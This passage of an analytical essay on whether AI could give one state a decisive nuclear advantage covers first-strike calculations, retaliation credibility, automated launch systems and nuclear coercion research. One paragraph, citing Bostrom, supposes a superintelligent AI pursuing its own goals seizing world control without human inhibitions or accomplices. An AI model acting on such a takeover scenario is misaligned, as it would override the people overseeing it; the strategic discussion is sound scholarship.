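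Patell and Guest think that several such measures together might reassure a rival that already has doubts. They also recognise that a promise not to use AI-designed weapons could suggest that the weapons are on their way. Suppose B thinks a decisive advantage is 80 percent likely to be possible, and gives A a 50 percent chance of getting it and an 80 percent chance of then using it to trample B. B then puts its overall chance of being trampled at 32 percent. If A's promise lowers B's estimate that A would use the advantage to 60 percent, but raises its estimate that A will get it to 70 percent, the overall chance rises to about 34 percent and B is slightly more worried.

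## Being willing to strike, and to strike back

State A's generals can estimate the odds of a successful attack, but its president has to decide whether to order one. If the attack misses some of State B's weapons, someone in B must decide whether to fire them at a country that could still destroy the rest of B.

### How large the prize must be

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a formula for the first decision. The paper is mainly about rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Tan argues that an AGI disaster would hurt the winner of the race as much as the loser, so the size of the disaster gives neither side a reason to wait. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where a state that holds back keeps the peace and survives.

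Let V be the value to A of disarming B, π the chance that the attack succeeds, D the loss if retaliation comes, and I the cost of mounting the attack. A's expected gain is πV − (1 − π)D − I. Tan values waiting at about zero, so A attacks only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. The first two rows of the table use A's chances of escaping retaliation after destroying 95 and 99 percent of B's launchers.

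| Chance of success (π) | Smallest prize that justifies an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 818 |
| 0.64 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 2 |

Raising π from 0.64 to 0.99 makes success only about one and a half times as likely, but it cuts the required prize from 58 to 2, because the risk of retaliation almost disappears.

The formula assigns retaliation the same loss, D, whether one warhead arrives or 50. In the running example, when at least one warhead arrives, the average number is about three after a 95 percent effective strike and 1.5 after a 99 percent effective one. If D = 100 represents three warheads, D is about 50 in the second case, and the threshold at 0.64 falls from 58 to 30.

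For an attack on B's NC3, the correction instead raises the threshold. A 90 percent chance of blocking every launch order seems to lower the threshold to 12, but a failure would let 54 warheads through. If harm rises in proportion to the number of warheads, D is 1,800 and the threshold is about 200. For a government that regards even one warhead as unacceptable damage, D is effectively infinite, and no prize is large enough unless success is certain.

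The formula also needs A's belief about π, since nobody knows the true value. Suppose A's analysts calculate 0.99, but the president thinks there is a one in ten chance that the analysts' whole picture of B's forces is wrong, in which case the attack would certainly bring retaliation. The president's π is then about 0.89, and the threshold rises from 2 to 13.

Finally, waiting may be worth much less than zero. If A expects waiting to cost W, the threshold becomes

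V > (I + (1 − π)D − W) / π

With π at 0.64 and W at 30, A needs a prize of only 11 instead of 58. If W reaches 37, the threshold is zero, and A would attack even if escaping the danger were its only gain. Fear might therefore lead a government to risk its cities even if it would never do so for dominance.

### Fear on both sides

If a full attack by B would do A 300 units of harm, three times as much as retaliation from a few surviving launchers, A needs to think such an attack only 10 percent likely for the expected harm to reach 30 units.

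Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how much fear it takes. Daniel Ellsberg was then an economist at RAND. He compared three outcomes for each superpower: no war, a war in which it strikes first, and a war in which it strikes second. The "critical risk" is the chance of an enemy attack at which striking first becomes as good as waiting:

critical risk = (no war − strike first) / (no war − strike second)

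If peace is worth 0 to A, a first strike that wins no prize is worth −37, and striking second is worth −300, the critical risk is 37/300, or about 12 percent. If A's chance of success rises to 0.9, the critical risk falls to about 4 percent, and at 0.99 it is below 1 percent. Better weapons therefore make A easier to frighten into attacking. Ellsberg warned that a state with a low critical risk might rationally attack on highly ambiguous evidence of the kind any warning system occasionally produces.

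He applied this to an American plan to put missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they would do little harm to a Soviet Union that struck first. They would do much more harm to one that struck second, and they would make an American first strike more attractive. Both countries' critical risks would therefore fall, weakening deterrence even though the United States had added missiles. Submarines, hardened silos and mobile missiles had the opposite effect, as long as they did little to improve a first strike. An AI system that finds B's launchers but does nothing to protect A's resembles the missiles in Europe.

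Each side's fear can also increase the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who understand their predicament can still become its victims because each fears what the other fears. He described a "multiplier" that enlarges small initial probabilities of attack. Suppose that in a crisis each government has a 2 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, plus half the probability it assigns to an attack by the other. The probabilities rise from 2 percent to 3, then 3.5, and eventually settle at 4. If each government adds nine tenths instead of half, they settle at 20 percent. If each adds the other's full probability, they keep rising until one side attacks.

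*First-Strike Stability*, a 1989 RAND report by Glenn Kent and David Thaler, later used the comparison between striking first and waiting to judge whole arsenals. It defines first-strike stability as the condition in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first. For each side, Kent and Thaler divided the cost of striking first by the cost of striking second, then multiplied the two ratios to get an index. A value near 1 means that neither side would gain much by going first.

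Harm in the running example can be measured by the number of warheads that arrive. Without missile defence, an average of 13.5 warheads reach A if it strikes first and destroys 95 percent of B's launchers, and 270 if B fires its whole force first, so A's ratio is 0.05. If peace does A no harm, this is also Ellsberg's critical risk: A does better by attacking if it thinks B is more than 5 percent likely to attack. B cannot disarm A, so it would suffer about as badly whether or not it struck first, and its ratio is near 1. The index is therefore about 0.05. The index alone does not show that only A is tempted to strike first, which matters for any attempt to calm the crisis.

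A might also have a defence that can engage ten missiles at once and stop 80 percent of the warheads they carry. If A strikes first, this defence cuts the average number of warheads that arrive from 13.5 to 2.7. If B fires everything first, 80 of its 90 missiles get past the defence, and 246 warheads arrive instead of 270. A's critical risk falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) likewise concluded that nationwide missile defences generally erode stability, although they considered the superpowers' position robust at the time.

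In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found that cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and could reduce it, because the types of weapons and where they were based mattered more. They recommended combining any cuts with better basing.

All these calculations assume that leaders compare costs calmly, which they may not do in a crisis. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, approached the same problem through models of how people make decisions. In the terms used here, a president who believes, rightly or wrongly, that war is inevitable assigns W a very high value and may attack for an advantage that would not tempt anyone else.

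### A strike that nobody can rehearse

A can test most parts of its plan separately, by firing missiles at a test range, hunting its own submarines, and running its search software on its own trucks. But it cannot test whether the parts work together against B's real forces when those forces are following orders that B would issue only in wartime.

Suppose the search software has correctly located all 1,000 launcher positions that A's analysts checked. The analysts could check only positions they already knew about from another source. A launcher that neither they nor the software has found does not count as an error, so the software could have a perfect score while ten launchers remain hidden in a tunnel. Lalwani made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, that a state cannot be certain where every weapon is unless it is also certain that it has seen through every countermeasure.

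A president would therefore have to trust an answer that nobody could fully verify, and order the launch of hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons because of it. Secrecy makes the answer harder to check, because A would risk a leak by asking many outsiders to look for mistakes. Winter-Levy also expects institutions to move more slowly than the technology. Even after an overnight breakthrough, a military would have to test the system, rewrite its plans and practise thousands of steps without alarming B.

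These are reasons for a careful leader to hesitate, but leaders may also trust a machine too much. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's conclusions without question. They also cite war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some teams learned of a cyber vulnerability in their opponent's NC3, and many of them used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Players do not risk their own cities, so these percentages do not predict what governments would do, but they are a reason to doubt that uncertainty alone would restrain everyone.

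### American advantages that went unused

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy writes that American leaders held back because they doubted the public would tolerate an unprovoked attack, did not want another war, and did not want the world to see them as the aggressor.

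They also had very few bombs. Official figures put the stockpile at two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The historian David Rosenberg adds in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that none of these bombs was assembled. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together, and only about 30 aircraft, all based in New Mexico, could drop them.

By 1949 the Air Force had a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. A military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that this would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have advanced into Western Europe. The United States had a nuclear monopoly but was not immune to retaliation, because its allies were exposed to a conventional attack. In Tan's terms, π was low if success meant a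 quick victory.

American restraint before 1949 is therefore weak evidence of how a government that could win in an hour would act. NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because Americans would find an unprovoked attack morally unacceptable and partly because it would probably not force a surrender. By late 1954, the stockpile exceeded 1,000 weapons and the practical objection was weaker, but President Eisenhower's national security policy still rejected preventive war.

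A harder test came in 1961, when the Soviet Union threatened Western access to Berlin. The standing American war plan, SIOP-62, called for an enormous attack. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives estimates of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths. On 5 September Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, criticised the plan in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum to General Maxwell Taylor, President Kennedy's military representative. Kaysen objected that SIOP-62 was essentially a plan for responding to a Soviet attack, and that the size of the response depended on how much warning the United States received. This made the plan poorly suited to a crisis in which Washington might have to escalate first.

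Kaysen's alternative, which he developed with Wohlstetter's former co-author Henry Rowen, was a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. It had 88 aiming points: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging airfields, and two points at each of up to eight missile sites. Kaysen calculated that 55 bombers would be enough even if a quarter of them never reached their targets. He expected fewer than a million Soviet deaths, and perhaps as few as 500,000.

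Unredacted cites evidence that SIOP-62's planners wanted up to 97 percent assurance against the first 200 targets. If Kaysen's bombers had had an independent 97 percent chance of hitting each of the 88 points, their chance of hitting all of them would have been only 7 percent. Kaysen's plan also targeted only intercontinental forces, so the Soviet bombers and missiles that could reach Western Europe would have remained.

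According to The American Prospect (1994), military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on first-strike plans in July 1961, and some senior Air Force and CIA officials apparently expected a US lead in missiles to make a successful strike possible in late 1963. Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to ask General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, how the Air Force would plan a small surprise attack on Soviet long-range forces. In reply, Power stressed the risk of waiting rather than the value of a victory. He said that the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was greatest then and in the coming year, and that the United States should strike first if nuclear war was inevitable.

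The National Security Archive concludes that Kennedy knew of the first-strike study but was more interested in ways to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Kaysen later said that he and Rowen had never urged anyone to carry out such a strike, according to the summary of Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986* (1986). The study was about what to do if fighting over Berlin was already escalating, and nobody proposed such an attack in peacetime.

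This record is evidence of restraint, but it covers one country and a few presidents. If the United States had had a 5 percent chance of attacking in each of 15 years of advantage, there would still have been a 46 percent chance that it didn't attack in any of them.

### Why a future leader might act differently

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, discussed the American nuclear monopoly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether an organisation or an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to take control of the world, and gave several reasons why a human government might not. Losing everything may be much worse for a country than doubling what it has would be good. People often follow rules, such as never starting a war, instead of calculating the best outcome. The government may be unsure whether its advantage is decisive. Many people would have to cooperate, and some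 might refuse or reveal the plan. Taking over may be bloody and expensive.

Bostrom argued that a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals might have none of these inhibitions. It could value each additional resource as much as the last, judge its own odds more accurately, and act without human accomplices. His argument is weaker for a president who only receives advice from an AI, because the president still has ordinary human values and rules. Even so, better forecasts could raise the president's π, cheap automated weapons could lower I, and a plan carried out by machines would give fewer officers a chance to object. Tan's formula leaves out the officers' refusal, though it may be among the more important safeguards.

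Another possible restraint is the nuclear taboo. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald uses this term for a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons, backed by the expectation of awful consequences for anyone who violates it. As Schwartz and Horowitz note, the taboo may help explain American restraint in Vietnam, where the enemy had no nuclear weapons. Others, including T. V. Paul, see only a weaker "tradition" of non-use. The difference could affect whether A strikes. A higher chance of success should not change its leaders' minds if they feel that using nuclear weapons is simply wrong, but if they mainly fear sanctions and damage to their reputation, they may stop worrying once nobody is strong enough to punish them.

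Surveys suggest that many citizens do not regard the prohibition as absolute. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a hypothetical war to Americans and found that a clear majority would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Survey respondents bear no responsibility for the deaths, and presidents may be more cautious. But the result makes it hard to argue that public opinion would reliably stop a president who wanted to strike.

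Pimpale lists the taboo on using nuclear weapons among the barriers an attacker must overcome, but expects it to weaken once small, accurate warheads reduce the death toll to the range of wars that countries are already willing to start. Such warheads would only partly answer the humanitarian objection. An attack with 200 of them would still break a prohibition on using any nuclear weapon, and A could not be sure that other states would judge it less harshly because the weapons were small. The taboo also offers B little protection against an attack with drones, conventional missiles or malware, which would not break it.

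Estimates of how many people a "clean" attack would kill have also been unreliable. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the American secretary of defense, told senators that a Soviet attack on American missile silos might kill only 15,000 to 25,000 people. In 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of Congress, estimated 2 million to 20 million. Much of the difference came from assumptions about fallout. Smaller warheads would reduce fallout, but A's leaders would also have to take the resulting estimate largely on trust.

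### Whether B would fire back

If A's strike leaves B with some weapons, A is in danger only if B fires them. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who led the drafting of NSC-68, doubted that a rational government would. In his 1976 Foreign Affairs article, *Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente*, he worried about a Soviet attack that destroyed most American missiles and bombers but left the cities standing. The surviving American submarines carried missiles that were too inaccurate to destroy silos but could hit Soviet cities. The Soviet Union would have kept enough weapons in reserve to destroy American cities in return, so the president would have to choose between accepting defeat and ordering an attack that would get most of his own people killed.

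In the running example, B could still land an average of 2.7 warheads on A after losing 95 percent of its launchers, but A could then destroy B's cities. Firing would not bring back B's lost weapons or protect anyone still alive. The threat to retaliate was useful before the attack because it might have deterred A, but carrying it out afterwards may only make things worse for B.

A's decision depends on how likely it thinks B is to fire back. At π = 0.64, the threshold of 58 applies only if A is certain that B will. If A puts the chance at 50 percent, its overall risk of retaliation falls from 36 to 18 percent and the threshold falls to 23. If A puts the chance at 10 percent, the threshold is about 5. Persuading A's leaders that B would be paralysed would therefore encourage an attack nearly as much as raising the technical odds of success to 97 percent.

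Nitze's scenario depends on B's leaders staying very calm. They must survive, learn within minutes that A has spared their cities, believe that it will continue to do so, and restrain officers who have just lost thousands of comrades. A would be unwise to count on this, particularly since an attack on hundreds of targets might kill millions. If A also destroys B's leaders and communications to prevent an order to fire, it may leave nobody who can order a surrender, and some crews may act on earlier instructions.

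A cleaner attack makes it more plausible that B would hold its fire, because B's leaders would have more left to lose. The same is true if B expects lenient terms, so A's promises of restraint, if believed, could weaken both B's resolve to retaliate and its motive for preventive war. If B's government expects A to destroy the country anyway, it has little reason to hold its fire.

### Deciding before the attack

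B can reduce the problem by deciding in advance. A British prime minister writes the letters of last resort soon after taking office, rather than while facing Nitze's dilemma. The prime minister may order the submarine commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or join an allied navy. Nobody else is supposed to know which, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

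The letters ensure that an attack on London will not prevent a decision, but that decision may be not to retaliate. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said in a later interview that he would have ordered a launch if it had become necessary. Denis Healey, who would have made the decision in the 1960s if an attack had killed the prime minister, said that he would not have retaliated. An attacker could not have known which kind of person wrote the letter. This uncertainty deters an attacker who needs near-certainty, but at π = 0.64 even a 50 percent chance that the letter contains an order not to retaliate would cut A's threshold by more than half.

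The Soviet Union's Perimeter system could shift the decision to retaliate from the leadership to a lower-level official. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone had switched it on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to the official, who was in a protected bunker. Despite the name "Dead Hand", a person still had to act, and that person might hesitate for the same reasons as a president. But the system made it harder for a country in A's position to escape retaliation by killing a few leaders.

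Perimeter could also make a crisis safer, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Soviet veterans told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 that the system was partly meant to restrain their own commanders in this way.

Full automation would also remove the official. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States consider an automated response system based on AI, because faster and stealthier weapons were leaving less time for a human decision. In principle, this answers Nitze's argument, because a program would fire even when firing was pointless, unless someone had designed it to take the destruction of its own country into account.

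#### Testing automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find such a threat more believable. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Everyone first read a vague warning, then read that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed that line, with either Putin or an AI system in control of the launch.

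The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and 56 percent did after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54 to 45 percent. Respondents put the probability of a Russian nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher when a computer was in control than when Putin was, and the share who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 11 to 20 percent.

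Respondents to that version read that a computer would make the "final decision", which may have exaggerated the contrast. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) removed the phrase for a second experiment with about 1,060 members of the public and a third with 117 members of Parliament. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* reports that automation still raised the public's belief in the threat by more than 13 percentage points. Members of Parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, but on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates and reluctant to gamble against a machine they could not bargain with.

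The experiments concern an aggressor's threat to use one weapon first, whereas B wants A to believe that it would retaliate even after being nearly disarmed. Automation might help B more, since the doubt in Nitze's scenario is entirely about whether a human would give the order. But people may already expect a country to avenge a nuclear attack, in which case automation would add little. The results are suggestive for B, but they do not measure how much automated retaliation would deter.

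The respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In reality, B would struggle to prove this. It could not show A the source code without helping A find a weakness, and it would have an incentive to keep a human in control while claiming to have automated its forces. Schwartz and Horowitz think that a partly believed claim might still have some effect, especially from a government that distrusted its own officers or was losing a war.

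If the claim is true, B accepts a constant risk of launching by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a computer error and did not pass the report on. An automatic system would have had no person to make that judgment. Even a 1 percent chance of a false launch each year becomes an 18 percent chance over 20 years. Engineers also have no data from real nuclear wars for training or testing the software.

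An automated system might even help A. If one program controls all of B's surviving launchers, a single flaw could stop them all from firing, whereas crews with sealed orders would have to fail one by one. Disconnecting the program from outside networks would not make it safe. The United States and Israel's Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, which was also disconnected. A state with a large lead in AI would be unusually well placed to find such a flaw, and B might not discover the flaw until the program failed to respond.

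## Gaining concessions without striking

State A may not need to strike if State B gives way to a threat. Strategists distinguish two kinds of threat. A uses a deterrent threat to stop B from doing something, such as invading a neighbour. Coercive gain comes from what Thomas Schelling called compellent threats, which A uses to make B change what it is already doing or give up something it already has. For example, A might demand that B withdraw from an island or shut down a data centre.

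Compelling is usually harder than deterring. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, point out that compellent threats, unlike deterrent ones, usually concern something less than the threatening state's vital interests. The political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann add that a state making a demand has, by definition, been living without what it wants. Pakistan has done without Indian-held Kashmir for decades, so India would have good reason to doubt a Pakistani threat to destroy New Delhi unless India handed Kashmir over. Carrying out the threat could bring sanctions, isolation and war, and nuclear weapons are poorly suited to taking land that the attacker hopes to inhabit.

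For a compellent threat to work, B has to believe that A can attack, that A will attack if B refuses, and that A will not attack if B agrees. The first belief is the perceived capability discussed earlier, and A may have to reveal a secret to create it. Writers on nuclear superiority say less about the third belief than about the first two, although Schelling wrote in 1960 that a threat of massive destruction needs a "corresponding implicit promise of non-destruction" if the enemy complies.

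### Why yielding has to be safe

Suppose an attack by A would cost B 100 and the concession that A demands would cost B 20. If B refuses, A attacks with probability q. If B yields, A attacks anyway with probability r. Refusing then costs B 100q on average, and yielding costs 20 + 100r, so B yields only if

q − r > 0.2

A's threat works only if yielding makes an attack on B sufficiently less likely. Suppose B would lose 100 in an attack and 20 by making the concession. If A has a modest advantage, the probability of attack might be 40 percent if B refuses (q) and only 5 percent if it yields (r). B's expected loss is then 40 from refusing and 25 from yielding, so it yields. If A has an overwhelming advantage, q might be 90 percent and r 75 percent. B's expected loss is then 90 from refusing and 95 from yielding, so it refuses, even though an attack is much more likely than in the first case.

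A larger advantage tends to raise r because it removes A's reasons to stop. While B can retaliate, A has something to lose by attacking a country that has just given it what it wanted. Once A is immune, B can rely only on A's promise to stop, and Patell and Guest's power shift problem applies to that promise too. The concession may also weaken B. If B gives up half of its launchers, it will be less able to resist a demand for the other half, and five concessions worth 20 each harm B as much as an attack.

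B does not have to trust A completely to yield. If refusal makes an attack certain, yielding is slightly better for B even when r is 75 percent. But with a threat this harsh, B will refuse if it sees even a 10 percent chance that A is bluffing. A would do better to demand less or make its promise more believable.

### How superiority might help

Matthew Kroenig, who earlier defended damage limitation, argues that a nuclear advantage helps a state win crises even if its rival can still retaliate. His theory, set out by Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, builds on Schelling's idea of brinkmanship, in which neither side threatens to start a nuclear war deliberately. Instead, each lets the danger of war rise and hopes the other will back down first. The highest risk of war that a state will accept is roughly

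highest acceptable risk = cost of yielding / cost of war

Suppose A would lose 10 by yielding and B would lose 30, and each would lose 100 in a war. A will accept up to a 10 percent risk of war and B up to 30 percent, so B outlasts A. If A acquires weapons that cut its losses in a war to 25, it will accept up to a 40 percent risk, and B has to back down. A's advantage changes the result even though A is still vulnerable to retaliation.

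The formula also shows why such an advantage is limited. If A demands something that would destroy B's government, yielding is as bad for B as war, so B will accept almost any risk. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear states therefore depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will take more risk.

Preble and Ruiz think Kroenig contradicts himself by recommending attacks on weapons while measuring the harm of war in deaths. This objection is weak, since a state destroys its enemy's weapons to reduce deaths among its own people. Their better argument is that nuclear retaliation is so catastrophic that leaders take even a small chance of it seriously. If so, they may not notice the difference between a loss of 25 and a loss of 100.

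### Two datasets with opposite results

Kroenig tested the theory on 20 crises from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, from the Korean War in 1950 to the stand-off that followed the 2001 attack on India's Parliament. He divided each crisis into pairs of opposing states and counted each state separately, which gave 52 observations. States with more nuclear weapons than their opponent achieved their basic goals 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for states with fewer. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, also uses 52 observations and reports that superior states were over ten times more likely to succeed. In the 2013 percentages, the success rate of superior states is only three and a half times as high, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences.

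Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at more than 200 compellent threats. Nuclear states got what they demanded 20 percent of the time, and states without nuclear weapons more than 30 percent. Preble and Ruiz cite similar figures from Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*: 16 percent for states with a nuclear monopoly over their target and 33 percent for states without nuclear weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2023) quotes Sechser and Fuhrmann's conclusion that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence."

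Kroenig compares nuclear states with one another and counts any success in a crisis, including successful deterrence, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones and count only demands for change. Both results could therefore be correct, but each side thinks the other made serious mistakes, and they argued about them on the blog The Duck of Minerva in 2013.

Sechser and Fuhrmann compared the superior side's record in Kroenig's 20 crises, only ten wins, to a coin flip, which is misleading because many of the crises had no winner. Their table lists only three wins for the inferior side, including Suez in 1956, which it counts as a victory for both superpowers. Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, made the same point using his own count, in which a superior state achieved its goals in 55 percent of the crises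 and an inferior one in 20 percent.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's other criticisms are stronger. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013), they object that Kroenig counts the Cuban missile crisis twice, as an American victory and as a Soviet defeat. Kroenig replies that this is standard practice, since both sides in a crisis can win or lose. That justifies recording both outcomes, but his 52 observations come from only 20 crises, so they aren't 52 independent pieces of evidence.

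How allies are counted matters even more. The Soviet Union prevailed in the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 despite American nuclear superiority. Kroenig compared Soviet weapons separately with British and French ones, so the crisis also produced four observations in which the Soviet Union was the superior state. When Sechser and Fuhrmann counted allies' weapons together, the effect of superiority disappeared. Kroenig answered that allies do not always act together. At Suez, for example, the United States was pressing Britain and France to withdraw. He also reported that his result held when he left out every state with a nuclear-armed protector. Counting allies together makes good sense for Berlin but little for Suez, so no single rule suits every crisis.

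Some of the victories also had little to do with coercion. In the Congo in 1964, the United States flew in Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages from rebels whom the Soviet Union supported. The Soviet Union objected, and Kroenig counted this as an American victory, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. The United States was a winner in seven of the superior side's ten victories. It had the world's largest economy and strongest navy as well as a large nuclear arsenal, and 20 crises are too few to separate the effects of these advantages with much confidence.

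Kroenig (2013) criticized the threats dataset in turn. In some of the statistical models in its online appendix, states with less conventional military power were more successful at compelling others. He found this so implausible that he concluded the data must be faulty. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that weak states have strong reasons to resist powerful ones, such as protecting their reputation. That explains why strong states' threats fail, but not why weak states' threats would succeed more often.

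One possible explanation is that the data leave out the easiest successes. Suppose a nuclear state wants something from 100 weaker countries. Sixty give way as soon as they learn what it wants. It openly threatens the other 40, and eight yield. Its recorded success rate is 20 percent, but it got its way with 68 of the 100. A non-nuclear state might win over 20 countries without threats and 24 of the remaining 80 with them. Its recorded rate would be higher, at 30 percent, even though it got its way with only 44. Kroenig himself rejected this explanation in the comments beneath his post, saying that the appendix had ruled it out. The blog's editor replied that such effects are very hard to deal with outside an experiment.

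Fanlo and Sukin (2023) found that nuclear superiority was associated with victory in crises when the two arsenals were of similar size, but gave no advantage when they were very unequal. They argue that a vastly inferior state risks annihilation, so it gives in before a crisis begins unless backing down would also threaten its existence. The unequal crises that do occur would then be mostly those in which yielding looked as bad to the weaker state as war. If A gained a huge advantage over B, B's most important concessions might therefore not appear in a list of crises, and the crises that did occur would be unusually hard for A to win.

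Later work has not settled the dispute. According to *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, David Logan re-examined the models from both sides and found little evidence that the nuclear balance affected either crises or compellent threats. In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, Logan (2022) also objects to measuring superiority by counting warheads, because the count leaves out other parts of a state's capability and what its leaders believe. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's table, the Soviet success in Angola in 1975 counts against the view that superiority helps, while the Soviet success in Afghanistan in 1979 counts in its favour, because the Soviet arsenal had become the larger one between those dates. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have disarmed the other at either date. A warhead count would be even worse at capturing an advantage based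 on AI, since A might find B's launchers without adding any warheads.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded their removal, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew them. The United States had a far larger nuclear arsenal, so Kroenig counts the crisis as a victory for the superior side.

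Preble and Ruiz see the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis as a compromise. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. They also argue that the leaders who had to make nuclear decisions did not feel that superiority gave them leverage. In June 1963, Kennedy said that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that leave an adversary "a choice of either a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war."

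Scholars disagree even about what advantage the United States had. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that crises follow different logics, which would explain why statistical results change with the choice of cases and coding. They conclude that the United States had no military incentive to use nuclear weapons first in 1962. A reply in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) argues that this is incorrect, citing both sides' forces and what American policymakers believed at the time.

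It's also unclear whether Kennedy was deterring or compelling. Kroenig asks whether the status quo was the situation just before the missiles arrived or just after. Kennedy was defending the status quo in the first case and demanding a change to it in the second. If experts cannot classify the most closely studied nuclear crisis, a dataset that contains only compellent threats must rest on many debatable decisions.

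Khrushchev's retreat is compatible with Kroenig's theory, but the United States also had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba and cared a great deal about missiles so close to its coast. The settlement is clearer evidence that making it safe to yield matters. Kennedy's promise not to invade gave Khrushchev reason to think removing the missiles would not expose Cuba to attack.

### Strong states that failed to coerce

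Winter-Levy and Lalwani gave 80,000 Hours several examples of economic or technological superiority failing to make opponents comply. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on what it cares about most. The United States had unquestionable technological dominance over its opponents in Vietnam and over the Taliban in Afghanistan, but lost both wars.

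Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons. They are good evidence against the idea that an AI-driven economic boom would be enough for A to dominate B, but they are not evidence of what B would do if it could no longer retaliate. Vietnam and Afghanistan seem more relevant, since neither opponent could threaten American cities with nuclear weapons. But the United States was trying to keep friendly governments in power, which required the cooperation of millions of people for years. A might have the same trouble if it wanted to govern B, but these wars would be a less useful guide if it only wanted B to give up its missiles.

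A believer in AI-enabled dominance can therefore accept most of the sceptics' findings. In all 20 of Kroenig's crises, as in the cases of Russia and North Korea, the weaker side had nuclear weapons or an ally that did. Under the brinkmanship formula, a state that would lose almost nothing in a war will accept any risk of one, however much its opponent cares about the dispute. On this view, the past cases don't test the kind of advantage that AI could provide.

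No historical case matches that condition exactly, but several come close. Sechser and Fuhrmann list American threats against Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990–91 and 2003, Serbia in 1999, and Afghanistan in 1998 and 2001. None of these opponents could seriously harm the American homeland by military means, yet all the threats failed. The United States then used force, so any opponent that thought it was bluffing was wrong. But some may have seen little to gain by giving in. In 2003 the United States demanded that Saddam Hussein leave Iraq, which would have ended his rule even if everyone kept their promises. One of the few successes they list is Haiti in 1994, where the military rulers agreed to step down in return for an amnesty while American troops were on their way.

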